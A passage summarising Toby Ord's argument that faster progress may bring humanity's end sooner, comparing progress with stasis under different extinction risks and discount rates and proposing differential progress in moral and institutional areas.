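| Progress comes one period sooner, and so does the end | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 14 |

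If humanity's end comes on a fixed date, such as when the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, people who skip a period at today's quality gain one at the highest quality. But progress might lead to an invention that destroys humanity soon after its discovery. People would then reach every stage sooner, including the last, and would lose a period without gaining another. Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that gets better as it goes on, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

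Ord thinks economists often miss the problem because their models assume that progress continues forever, so there is always a better year to bring forward. He doesn't conclude that faster progress is bad. If humanity's final years would be ten times as good as today's, a 10% chance that the end is on a fixed date is enough for faster progress to break even. He is open to the separate argument that progress might make humanity last longer, but notes that there is little natural risk for progress to remove.

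The same reasoning applies in reverse to a temporary halt in all progress. If humanity will end on a fixed date, a ten-year halt replaces ten of the best years with ten more like today's. If a future invention will end humanity, the halt adds ten years. For a population of ten billion, that is a billion lifetimes. But a halt to technology would not delay every end that depends on what people do. Ord's examples also include resources running out and civilization decaying under its own bureaucracy, and both could happen while technology stood still.

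Ord leaves open whether progress is better than permanent stasis, and says his argument does not directly undermine the claim that it is. The answer depends on how each would end. Suppose progress would raise the quality of life steadily from today's level of 1 to 5 over 1,000 years and then destroy humanity. That future would be worth as much as 3,000 years at today's level. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, stasis at today's level would last 1,000 years on average and be worth a third as much as progress. With a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, it would be worth 290 times as much. So even a total utilitarian, who has the strongest reason to fear a permanent halt, should prefer stasis if progress will end in self-destruction and stasis is safe enough.

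Discounting future well-being can hide how much longer a safer plateau would last. If well-being loses 2% of its value for each year it is in the future, a plateau is worth about 48 years of life at today's level when the hazard is 0.1% a year, and about 50 years when it is 1 in 870,000. The lower hazard adds about 869,000 years to the plateau's expected length, but they hardly count. A society that discounted the future this way might still favor faster progress, but Ord objects that it would be taking from later people to benefit earlier ones.

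Ord suggests extending differential technological development to progress of every kind. If speeding up everything is harmful on balance but speeding up some things is good, then speeding up the rest must be worse than average. Ord thinks this might mean favoring moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even delaying science, technology and economic growth. Moral and institutional progress could continue during a halt to technology, and could make life on the plateau better as well as longer.
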